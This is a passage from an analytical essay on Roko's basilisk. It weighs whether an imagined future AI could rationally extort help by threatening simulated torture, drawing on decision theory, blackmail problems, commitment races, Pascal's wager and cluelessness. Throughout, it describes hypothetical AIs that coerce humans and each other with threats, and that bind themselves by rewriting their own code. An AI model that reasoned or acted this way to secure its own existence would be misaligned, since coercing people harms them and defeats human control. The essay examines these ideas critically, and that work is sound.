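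The original exchange is an imaginary dialogue by Soares about a bargain rather than a threat. His opponent hopes that a paperclip-maximizing AI will leave humanity one star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, in case the humans released it because they could tell it would return the favor. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough that they couldn't tell. Reaching odds of 10²⁴ to 1 takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and the humans' attempt to understand the AI would leave traces. The AI could see from those traces that they had never examined the part of its mind that mattered. Soares offers this as a guess.

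Bargains and threats raise the same problem, because both require the AI to use resources after the human has already acted. But punishing one person would take far fewer resources than giving up a star system. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If a simulation were as efficient as a brain, torturing one person for the whole life of a Sun-like star would take about one part in 2 × 10²⁵ of the star's output, or about one part in 2 × 10⁴⁹ of Soares's total.

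One donor's help is also worth far less to the AI than a universe. Suppose her help would have raised the AI's chance of existing by one in a trillion. Punishing her would then be worth the resources it used if it raised her chance of helping by even 1 in 2 × 10³⁷. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the AI would need much greater confidence than Soares's figure before it could rule out punishment as a waste of resources. It may not be able to trust its own reasoning to that degree.

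At this scale, however, the AI also has to know which way the effect goes, because being willing to punish might make people less likely to help. Roko himself responded to the threat by opposing the AI. For someone like him, *b* is greater than *a*, and following through works against the AI. A dependence too small to measure could run in either direction. Unless the AI has some reason to think it favours punishment, the expected gain is about zero, however few resources the torture takes.

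### Which side the argument favours

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument for people alive today. The research on imperfect knowledge shows that a weak signal can support cooperation, but in each example the signal depends on what the other party will actually do. No one has such a signal from an AI that nobody has designed. The researcher Andrew Critch argues that in acausal trade generally, a short proof about the other party could replace a simulation of it, but here the proof would still have to be about that particular AI.

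The illustrative estimate gave P5 a 5% chance. That now looks too high, because an AI that reasons well has a motive to punish only if it finds that the person's choice tracked its policy. An AI that reasons badly might punish her anyway, so the figure should not be zero.

None of this rules out acausal threats between advanced AIs. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats between humans and AIs probably fail, but worries about what will happen once AI exists. Two AIs that can inspect each other's code would be in a situation much closer to Alice and Bob's.

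The judgement about humans is also unproven. A proof would need a general account of what else would change if a procedure gave a different output, which logical decision theories still lack. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* singles out agents who act on an imperfect model of someone else as a hard case. Even an opponent who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite is difficult to represent properly.

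With such an account, one could calculate *a* − *b* for a weak predictor and a much stronger agent. Yudkowsky's side would be right if the difference were always zero when the predictor would have the same evidence whether the threat was real or a bluff. A single counterexample would refute that claim. It would consist of two explicit programs, where the weaker has only a crude model of the stronger, and the stronger is free to bluff but provably does better by carrying out its threat.

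## Whether a rational person would give in

P7, the premise that the threat moves the person, differs from the other premises because she has some control over whether it is true. She cannot decide whether a powerful AI will exist or how it will reason, but she can decide how to respond to the idea of one. If she would refuse whatever the AI did, then *a* and *b* in Bob's inequality are both zero, and the AI gains nothing by threatening or punishing her. Most people ignore threats of this kind, but decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational.

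### Threats and offers

A person with a refusal policy, meaning a settled disposition not to give in to threats whatever the threatened harm, needs some way to tell a threat from an offer. Both have the form "I will treat you better if you do this than if you don't," and a person who turned down every such proposal would have to turn down her salary. The difference depends on a baseline, which is how the other party would have treated her if it had no hope of influencing her. She ends up at the baseline if she declines an offer, but below it if she refuses a threat.

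People can disagree about the baseline. Suppose a factory owner has polluted a river for years and proposes to stop if the village downstream pays him. If he would have gone on polluting anyway, his proposal is an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened. Villagers who think they have a right to clean water will compare it with a clean river instead and call it a threat. If he pollutes only because he hopes they will pay him to stop, it is a threat under either baseline.

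It is easier to see that Roko's AI is making a threat. It gives people who never heard of existential risk a world of fun and plenty, and it has no strategic reason to treat them otherwise, so their treatment is a natural baseline. It treats the donors it punishes far worse than that. If it gave everyone the same good life and its supporters something extra, it would be making an offer. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that sensible agents would accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore acausal blackmail, though he had no formal proof. His proposal works only for agents who can tell trade from blackmail.

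Even careful agents may draw the line in different places. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

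Suppose the two AIs are dividing 10 units of a resource, and the second can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for the first and 3.33 for the second. An AI that asks for 6.67 in good faith may meet one that regards anything above 5 as bullying. In Kokotajlo's story, the two end up at war.

### Three blackmail problems

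Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called mechanical blackmail to compare decision theories. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will stop only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts him perfectly and runs the program only if she expects him to pay. The target has received her letter and must decide whether to pay.

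If he follows CDT, he pays, because the program is already running and he can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the main traditional rival to CDT, an agent should choose the act he would most like to learn he had chosen. Now that he has the letter, learning that he had refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000, so he pays under EDT too. Followers of either theory would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

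Under functional decision theory (FDT), the target considers what would happen if his decision procedure responded to such a letter by paying or by refusing. If it paid, the blackmailer would foresee this, run the program and collect $1,000, whereas if it refused, she would foresee that and leave him alone. He therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

A perfect predictor would never send him that letter, so the more revealing version has a predictor who sometimes makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so he still refuses. He does so even though he can infer from the letter that she has made a mistake and that he is about to lose a million dollars. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say he would pay at 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since 0.011% of a million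 is only $110.)

A target who follows FDT therefore won't always refuse to pay. At the same 0.09% error rate, the target would pay if the harm were $2,000,000, because refusing would then cost $1,800 on average.

CDT and EDT disagree about a second case, in which the letter contains no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or if there are termites and she will not pay. Under EDT she pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. But her choice does not affect whether there are termites, so homeowners who pay have just as many infestations as those who refuse, and also lose $1,000 whenever there are no termites. Under CDT and FDT she refuses.

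A reader might treat the basilisk in the same way and donate because she wants to be the kind of person a future AI spares. Unless her donation affects what the AI does, it only gives her evidence that she is that kind of person, without making her any safer.

The third case is the Retro Blackmail problem, in which a researcher uses an AI's stolen original code to predict what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT pays, because paying costs less than the damage. It also turns down a patch that would make it refuse to pay, because it believes the patch cannot affect the researcher's prediction. If he released the virus anyway, the patched AI would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calculates that the AI might pay $49 million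 to avoid the patch.

An agent that counts on the stolen version to reason as it does accepts the patch, and the researcher leaves it alone.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate below 0.1% | Pays $1,000 | Pays $1,000 | Refuses |
| Termite letter | Refuses | Pays $1,000 | Refuses |
| Retro blackmail, once the virus is out | Pays $100 million | Pays $100 million | Refuses |

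### The case for paying

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice on blackmail is "insane". He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep it quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you are certain never to be in such a position again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who refuse rarely receive blackmail. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

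In the mechanical blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the losses of people who pay with those of people who refuse, while Schwarz considers what a refuser should do after getting a letter. Suppose a million people would pay, another million would refuse, and the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of the refusers for payers. All the payers get letters and lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Only 900 refusers get letters, but they lose $1 million each, or $900 million in total. The refusers lose less as a group, but each of the 900 would save $999,000 by paying.

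Schwarz's predictor is fallible, so some people who refuse will still get letters. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a post defending FDT, complains that critics only ever find zero-probability worlds in which their own theory does better. That complaint would be fair if the predictor were perfect.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. She left a note telling you so, and you are the last person in the universe. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take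 the left box, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. He thinks any decent theory must accept that when you are certain of the outcome of each option, you should take the better one.

In the comments under MacAskill's critique, the decision theorist Abram Demski replied that anyone who states a decision problem should also state how people come to be in it, and should judge a policy by the odds before anyone saw the bomb. On those odds, going left saves $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion. His reasoning is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who is looking at the bomb.

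Both critics think a person can have the benefits of refusing without following FDT. MacAskill separates the right act from the right sort of person to be. Paying may be the right act once the letter arrives, even though it is better to be someone who refuses. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but has so much pride that it would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit. Blackmailers would avoid this agent as they would an FDT agent. But in mechanical blackmail, the target would have to value defiance at more than $999,000, and few people have enough pride to outweigh a threat of torture.

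*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and suggests reading FDT as a theory about which commitments to make. On that reading, much of the conflict disappears, because defenders of CDT already agree that committing to refuse can be worthwhile.

The impasse matters less for the basilisk than for ordinary blackmail, because the AI does not exist yet and its choices lie in the future. What a person does today can causally affect those choices, so it is still possible to avoid being blackmailed. If the AI will spare people whom threats could not have influenced, then even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to become one of them.

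Complying can also be rational under CDT. Donating today leaves a record for the AI to find, so if she is confident that it will punish anyone without such a record, she can protect herself by donating. She doesn't need the unusual decision theory that would give the AI a motive for punishing her.

Another of MacAskill's objections is a bigger problem for a person who relies on FDT. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tended to take both, a predictor could do well by knowing only people's nationality. The predictor would not be modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT would treat the link between prediction and choice as mere correlation. An AI might similarly guess who would give in from their age, income and reading habits. A person's refusal would not change that guess, so FDT's argument for refusing would not apply to them.

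### When refusing costs less

Whichever theory she prefers, she can compare how much she would lose on average under each of the two policies. Let *q* be the chance that the AI threatens her even though she refuses, *f* the chance that it then carries out the threat, and *H* the harm if it does. If she refuses, her average loss is *q* × *f* × *H*.

In ordinary blackmail a target can wait for a demand before paying. The basilisk never sends one. A person who complies on merely imagining the threat pays the cost of complying, *c*, for certain, whether or not any AI ever threatens her. Refusing is therefore better when:

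*q* × *f* × *H* < *c*

This is biased toward complying, because it assumes that complying makes a person completely safe. Any remaining danger, such as an agent that punishes compliance, belongs on the right-hand side with *c* and strengthens the case for refusing.

Suppose she considers the punishment 100,000 times as bad as the sacrifice. Refusing is better if *q* × *f* is below 1 in 100,000. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI would follow through, *q* has to be below 1 in 1,000. *q* accounts for the chance that no such AI will ever exist, and it covers only cases in which the AI threatens someone who refuses, which a well-informed AI would have little reason to do. But anybody can make *H* larger by imagining a worse punishment, and if *q* and *f* stay the same, a large enough *H* makes giving in the better choice. That is a problem for P9, which concerns how to weigh a tiny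 chance of an enormous harm.

Refusing lowers *q* only if the AI responds to refusal. An AI that wants revenge or follows a fixed rule from its builders would punish her anyway. An AI might also mistake her for someone who would have given in.

The number of people the AI threatens also matters. In the earlier example, it threatened 100 people, 60 complied, and it punished the 40 who refused because it had one policy for everyone. On the same figures, the policy would be justified even if only one person complied, provided a bluff would have persuaded nobody. The AI would gain 100 from that person and lose 99 by punishing the rest. Refusing along with many others therefore doesn't protect a person if the AI treats everyone alike.

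An AI that can tell people apart would do better to spare anyone who would have refused whatever it did, since punishing them would not make anyone comply. But if it spared every refuser, people who would otherwise have complied could refuse too. It therefore has to distinguish settled refusers from people who refused only because they hoped to escape punishment. It might do this by watching how a copy faithful enough for P4 responds to different threats, but it probably could not do it from bank records alone.

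### Which outcome to expect

Alice and Bob's payoffs show the loop between punishment and compliance in its simplest form.

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob would punish refusal | Alice −10, Bob 100 | Alice −50, Bob −1 |
| Bob would not punish | Alice −10, Bob 100 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

The two stable outcomes are payment under threat and refusal without punishment.

The first of these outcomes, in which Alice pays and Bob is willing to punish her, is less secure. If Alice is going to pay, Bob gets 100 whether or not he is willing to punish her, so he gains nothing by being willing. If there is any chance that she will refuse, he does better by not being willing. But when Alice refuses and Bob does not punish, each would lose by changing alone. So if they choose without knowing each other's policy, there is some reason to expect Alice to refuse.

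This changes if one of them can read the other's policy before choosing, because the reader then has to take that policy as given. If Alice can read Bob's policy, he can pick the top row and she will pay. If Bob can read hers first, she can commit to refusing and he will leave her alone.

In the basilisk, the AI can look at what the person did, but she can't see its policy. Her policy is therefore fixed, and the AI has to respond to it. This is a good argument for refusing, and it depends on her ignorance of the AI's policy, which also makes bluffing attractive to the AI.

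A person who refuses threats can still benefit from a deal. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob and 10 to Alice. If he cannot frighten her into leaving it, he can offer her something worth 30 to her in return. If that costs him 30, he gains 70 and she gains 20.

### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, everyone has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. His examples involve what he calls consequentialists, agents who look only at the consequences of their options and ignore how those options arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. When two consequentialists play, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

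"First" here means before learning of a rival's commitment, not earlier in clock time. An agent gradually learns about the others as it thinks, and once it learns of a rival's commitment, it has to treat that commitment as fixed when making its own. So an agent has a reason to commit before thinking very much, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. *The Commitment Races problem* illustrates this with a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, fortunately, could not bind herself to do it.

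Yudkowsky replied that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent would get into these races. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10, an even split is fair, and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than:

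5/6 × $6 = $5

The proposer would have done at least as well by asking for the fair amount. If he demands $9, the responder accepts with a probability of just under 5/9, so he again expects less than $5. Committing to the demand earlier does not help him, because the responder's rule ignores who committed first.

Under this rule, a responder faced with a demand for $6 gets $4 five times out of six, or about $3.33 on average, when she could have had $4 by always accepting. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that she keeps the punishment this small because the proposer may have made an honest mistake about what is fair. The AIs dividing 10 units also benefit from this restraint. The second AI thinks 5 is fair and faces a demand for 6.67, so it accepts just under 75% of the time. They lose the deal about one time in four, which is much better than a war.

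A threatener's fair share is nothing, since Alice owes Bob no money. Because punishing her costs him 1, she could give in up to 1 time in 101 and he still wouldn't gain on average. If she gave in more often, threatening her would become profitable. If an AI needed almost no resources to punish people, they could almost never give in without making its threats profitable.

Yudkowsky's rule does not end every race. An opponent can apply the same idea to standards of fairness by punishing anyone whose standard differs from its own to make them change it, and if both sides do this, they are racing again. Yudkowsky's responder is also not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because she will give up $4 over how the offer came about. The rule describes how a well-designed agent might avoid the problem, but people could still build AIs that behave more like Kokotajlo's bullies.

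*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed another way out, which was to commit before simulating the other party. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method may prevent a disaster when both sides have already raced and their demands conflict slightly.

### Committing too late

Someone who read about the basilisk before she had ever considered refusing may fear that it is now too late to commit to refusing. In retro blackmail, a follower of CDT really is too late, because the researcher already has her code and she considers his prediction beyond her control. But the basilisk's AI has not yet modeled the reader, and when it does, it can take account of whatever she decides today.

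Followers of FDT do what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, even if they made no such commitment and think of it only after the threat arrives.

Someone who has already donated out of fear is in a slightly worse position, since she has given the AI evidence that threats can influence her. Donating more out of fear would add to that evidence. Her past donations do not oblige her to continue, and stopping would weaken the evidence they gave.

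Nobody can become perfectly firm just by deciding to. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out that a human can understand a decision theory in depth without implementing it. So a person can learn how acausal threats are meant to work without becoming vulnerable to them, and someone who agrees with the argument for refusal might still give in under pressure. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, choosing policies as though he had not yet observed anything. He was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself to this.

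### Threats between AIs

Refusal is a strong policy for humans mainly because they cannot see what the AI will do, so threats between AIs that can inspect each other are still a worry. Kokotajlo adds that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which no human can do, and that some AIs may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate. AIs may also care less about their reputations if they expect to meet few other powerful agents. An AI that learned to handle threats by studying people might learn to give in, because people often pay ransoms.

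Some researchers hope to limit the damage from threats without first working out who should give in. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as under the original approach. For example, an AI might arrange to respond to threats against some worthless token exactly as it would to threats against something it values. A threatener who accepted the arrangement would be just as likely to get what it demanded. If the AI refused and the threatener followed through, only the token would be lost.

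## Rival agents with opposite demands

Someone who obeys one imagined AI may anger another. P8, the premise that no comparable agent would punish her for complying, has a 10% chance of being true in the illustrative estimate. The case for obeying the basilisk resembles Blaise Pascal's case for believing in God, and philosophers have argued about a similar premise in Pascal's case since the eighteenth century. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and treats expectations about superintelligent AI as a kind of "implicit religion".

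### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his main argument in a table like this one, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite amounts of happiness:

| The bet | If there is a God | If there is no God |
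|---|---|---|
| For God | Infinite happiness (∞) | f1 |
| Against God | f2 | f3 |

If God exists with probability *p*, wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × *p* + f1 × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero, however small. Wagering against God has a finite expected value, so Pascal concludes that a rational person wagers for God.

The basilisk replaces the infinite reward in Pascal's wager with an enormous punishment. Betting on God also can't affect whether God exists, whereas the AI wants help because help makes it more likely to exist. One donor's effect on that likelihood is small enough to leave out of the calculations below.

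Denis Diderot objected to Pascal's wager in 1746: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal's table considers only one God, and its second column, where that God does not exist, includes every case in which some other god does. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's examples of rival faiths included those of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, Sunni Muslims and the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Another philosopher, Cargile, showed that there is no limit to the gods one can invent, since for each real number one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

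Diderot's remark damages the wager less than it seems to. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan adds a god who saves only Muslims. Christians and Muslims then each have a chance of infinite happiness, and unbelievers still have none, so an unbeliever would still do better to pick a religion. To defend her unbelief, she would have to add a god who saves unbelievers and annihilates believers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention an even more awkward candidate, Martin's "perverse master", who might punish people who wager for him and reward those who don't.

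Some critics think that any chance at all of such a god defeats Pascal, because unbelief then has infinite expected value too. Duncan disagrees. He imagines choosing between two free lottery tickets. The draw is a single marble from an urn of a million, only one of which is white. SAFE BET wins if the marble is black, and LONG SHOT wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to treat them as equally good.

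Duncan therefore replaces infinity with *H*, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Let pc be the probability of a god who favours Christians, ps the probability of one who favours sceptics, and *f* the net worldly cost of believing. Christian belief is then the better bet only if:

pc − ps > *f* / *H*

Because *H* is so large, the right-hand side is almost zero, and the answer depends on which god is likelier.

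### Two AIs

For any AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, one can describe another that punishes people who did. The blog post *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* lists several variants, including one that tortures anyone who helped to create the standard basilisk and one that tortures people who did not help and also farms sweet potatoes. Helping to create one AI makes others less likely, so an AI with different goals might want to deter people from helping its rivals. An AI that wanted extortion to fail might punish people who give in to it.

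Some rivals, like Diderot's imam, give a person no reason to refuse. Suppose two AIs each punish everyone who did not help them in particular. Someone who helps neither is in danger from both, while someone who helps the first is in danger only from the second. P8 fails in a way that favours refusal only if some agent treats people who helped the first AI worse than people who helped nobody.

Call the first AI A and this kind of rival B. Let *p* be the probability that A comes to exist and punishes her if she refuses. Let *q*, which had a different meaning in the discussion of refusal, be the probability that B comes to exist and punishes her if she complies. Each punishment does harm *H*, and complying costs *c* for certain. Her average losses are:

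- Refuse: *p* × *H*
- Comply: *q* × *H* + *c*

Complying is better only if:

*p* − *q* > *c* / *H*

This has the same form as Duncan's inequality.

Suppose complying means a loss of 1 and being punished means a loss of 100,000. Let *p* be about 27 in 100,000, the product of the made-up figures in the illustrative estimate, leaving out P8.

| Probability of B's punishment (*q*) | Loss if she refuses | Loss if she complies | Better choice |
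|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 1 | Comply |
| 20 in 100,000 | 27 | 21 | Comply |
| 26 in 100,000 | 27 | 27 | Neither |
| 27 in 100,000 | 27 | 28 | Refuse |
| 40 in 100,000 | 27 | 41 | Refuse |

P8 is therefore stricter than it needs to be. She could have a reason to comply even if B is possible, provided B is sufficiently less likely than A. But B only has to be about as likely as A to defeat the argument, even if both are unlikely.

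B also changes the effect of imagining a worse punishment. When A is the only agent, a large enough *H* always makes complying the better choice. But suppose *q* is 28 in 100,000, slightly above *p*. If *H* rises to 10 million, the expected loss is 2,700 from refusing and 2,801 from complying, so the worse punishment strengthens the case for refusing. Assuming that A's tortures are a thousand times worse than B's would restore the argument for complying, but it is just as easy to assume the reverse.

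### Whether the two probabilities cancel

Someone might argue that *p* equals *q* because nobody knows anything about either AI. This argument applies the principle of indifference, under which a person should give two claims the same probability if she has no more reason to believe one than the other.

Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves imagines that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book's cover is a single colour. The probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours. A participant in the LessWrong thread on acausal threats made a similar mistake. He assumed at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible agents on each side of an acausal deal and concluded that the expected gain was too small to justify even a tiny amount of thought.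 The thread's author replied that this treats every conceivable agent as equally likely.

Greaves defends the principle in some cases. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long series of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But not helping her might do so too, and for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. These effects therefore don't change which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

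If she is right, arbitrary demands cancel out, because an AI that punishes people for eating vanilla ice cream on a Tuesday has an exact counterpart that punishes people for not eating it.

A and B are not exact counterparts, because A acts on a wish to exist, which many kinds of AI might have, while B needs a reason to care about people who helped A. The thread's author thinks this makes A more likely than B. However, any AI that A's supporters made less likely to exist would have such a reason, and there could be many such AIs for each A.

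Another participant thought that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group of possible AIs, because their builders would all aim for similar values, while failed attempts would produce widely varying ones. Such an AI would probably not torture anyone for refusing or for complying. The thread's author replied that the AIs without human values might form a coalition and extort people jointly. But those AIs might differ from one another as much as from the humane ones, and an AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of itself has little reason to help another do the same.

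He also suggested that a superintelligence would see a slightly altered version of itself as practically the same being, and so not as a rival. The other participant replied that if a person's help can alter the AI only slightly, the AI has no reason to threaten her.

### Fame as a tie-breaker

Defenders of Pascal have looked for reasons to think his God is more likely than the alternatives. Jordan suggests that some outlandish gods have "no backing of tradition". Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, because perfection implies all of God's other traditional attributes.

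The standard basilisk is supported by its fame rather than by tradition. The thread's author calls it more of a "Schelling point" than its rivals, meaning an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Far more people have heard of A than of B, so more people might act on A's threat, and A would have more to gain from making it.

The other participant answered that what stands out to "largely clueless humans" has very little to do with which AI comes to exist. People who build AIs don't choose designs by how often people have discussed them on forums. The thread's author accepted this, but thought fame might still influence what an AI chooses to do once it exists.

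That is a better argument, because a threat that nobody has thought of cannot influence anybody. But fame makes a bluff as effective as a real threat, so it gives A no reason to carry out the punishment. It also favours A only slightly over B, since anyone who has heard of A can easily think of B.

People think of A first because it is famous, and it is famous because Roko posted it, Yudkowsky banned it and journalists found it a good story. If a LessWrong user had posted about B in July 2010 instead, B might be the famous one, and each AI would be about as likely as it is now. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, discusses how people should choose between charitable projects when they cannot conceive of many of the possible outcomes, a condition he calls unawareness. He argues that the possibilities people do think of are a biased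 sample, shaped by their interests, conversations and reading. Some kinds of risk aversion can also make bad outcomes more noticeable.

The thread's author objected that we are not completely ignorant about superintelligence. In chess, nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn more readily than a queen. But nobody knows the corresponding rules for how a superintelligence would treat people who tried to predict it, so it is hard to say whether A's behaviour or B's is less likely.

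### Equal, or impossible to compare

Saying that the two probabilities are equal is different from saying that nobody can compare them. If *p* and *q* are equal, the cost of complying decides the question, so she should refuse even if that cost is a single cent. If nobody can compare them, a small cost is not enough to decide whether she should comply.

Greaves uses "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to expect much better unforeseen consequences from one act, other reasons to expect them from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives that the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and this effect could be good or bad and may matter more than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments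 on both sides, but they are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

Greaves suggests that in such cases a set of probabilities may represent a person's beliefs more accurately than a single number. Under DiGiovanni's rule for such sets, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. If neither option meets this standard, and their expected values are not equal on every assignment, they are incomparable.

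In the example with A and B, suppose *p* is still 27 in 100,000, but the evidence allows any value of *q* from 17 to 37 in 100,000. The expected loss is 27 from refusing and between 18 and 38 from complying. Complying is better by as much as 9 for some values of *q*, and refusing is better by as much as 11 for others, so the two options are incomparable. They would still be incomparable if the loss from complying itself rose from 1 to 5.

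Duncan reaches a similar verdict about Pascal's gods. He thinks that scripture gives a little support to a god who favours Christians. But Pascal's wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence, and Duncan finds it less appalling for a god to reward them for withholding belief than to punish them for it. This gives a little support to a god who favours sceptics. He doubts that anyone can weigh such considerations finely enough to detect a difference of 0.001%. That equals the margin of 1 in 100,000 that decides between complying and refusing in the example.

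A more traditional Bayesian would say that a rational person always has exact probabilities, and Greaves allows that this may be right. Such a person would settle on a value for *q* and act on it, complying if it was 25 in 100,000 and refusing if it was 27. But it is hard to see what evidence could lead her to one figure over the other.

In a later essay, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that not knowing which way unknown effects point is no reason to think they balance exactly, and that discovering a new consideration should change what one expects from those still undiscovered. He also denies that an intuitive guess can settle the question, because the guess is only one more piece of evidence to weigh. A frightened reader may feel strongly that A is more likely than B, but fear would probably produce this feeling whether or not A was more likely.

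DiGiovanni's argument is about the total consequences of an act for everyone, whereas a person afraid of the basilisk is asking only about the consequences for herself. He thinks people can trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms and have a record of success in similar cases. That covers most decisions about one's own safety but not this one, because nobody understands how a future superintelligence would choose whom to punish or has a record of predicting such choices.

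Greaves considers several rules for choosing between options that are incomparable in this way. The most permissive rule allows an act unless some other act is better on every probability assignment, so a person may comply or refuse. The most restrictive rule forbids an act if any other act is better on even one assignment, so it forbids both complying and refusing.

So if *p* and *q* are incomparable, rival agents refute the basilisk argument's claim that the threat of punishment makes complying rationally required, but they do not show that complying is irrational. She still has her ordinary reasons for deciding what to do with her money and time. DiGiovanni also mentions bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and comparing the rest. If she brackets both punishments, only the money and time she would spend complying remain, and she should refuse.

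### Norms among many agents

In his 2023 essay on "acausal normalcy", Andrew Critch argues that fixating on a deal with any single agent is a mistake. In the usual stories, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch would replace the simulations with proofs, which need much less computation because a proof about proofs can be finite.

His example is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both civilisations follow some norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose they have adopted a policy that makes line 3 below true. Then *x* follows in six lines:

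1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by ordinary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because anyone who can prove *x* can use line 1 to prove the rest.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the policy.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither civilisation has to simulate the other. A commenter doubted that this is the right model because searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computing power and nobody knows how to extend such results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

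Critch also argues that an agent gains more by doing what many others value than by satisfying one of them. If many civilisations value the same thing, an agent that provides it could earn rewards from all of them. Civilisations can also influence which norms become widespread, and might refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo. He thinks humanity has long been doing something like this and calling it moral philosophy.

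The norms he expects are mostly about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under such norms, people should get my consent before entering my home, and aliens should get humanity's consent in some form before visiting Earth. Torturing people to extort help from them would clearly violate a norm of this kind. If enough agents upheld it, A would have more to lose by punishing anyone, and *p* would be lower. The norm would also discourage B, so it doesn't follow that *q* would be higher than *p*.

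Critch doesn't think these norms are self-enforcing. Humans often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover the norms and obey them.

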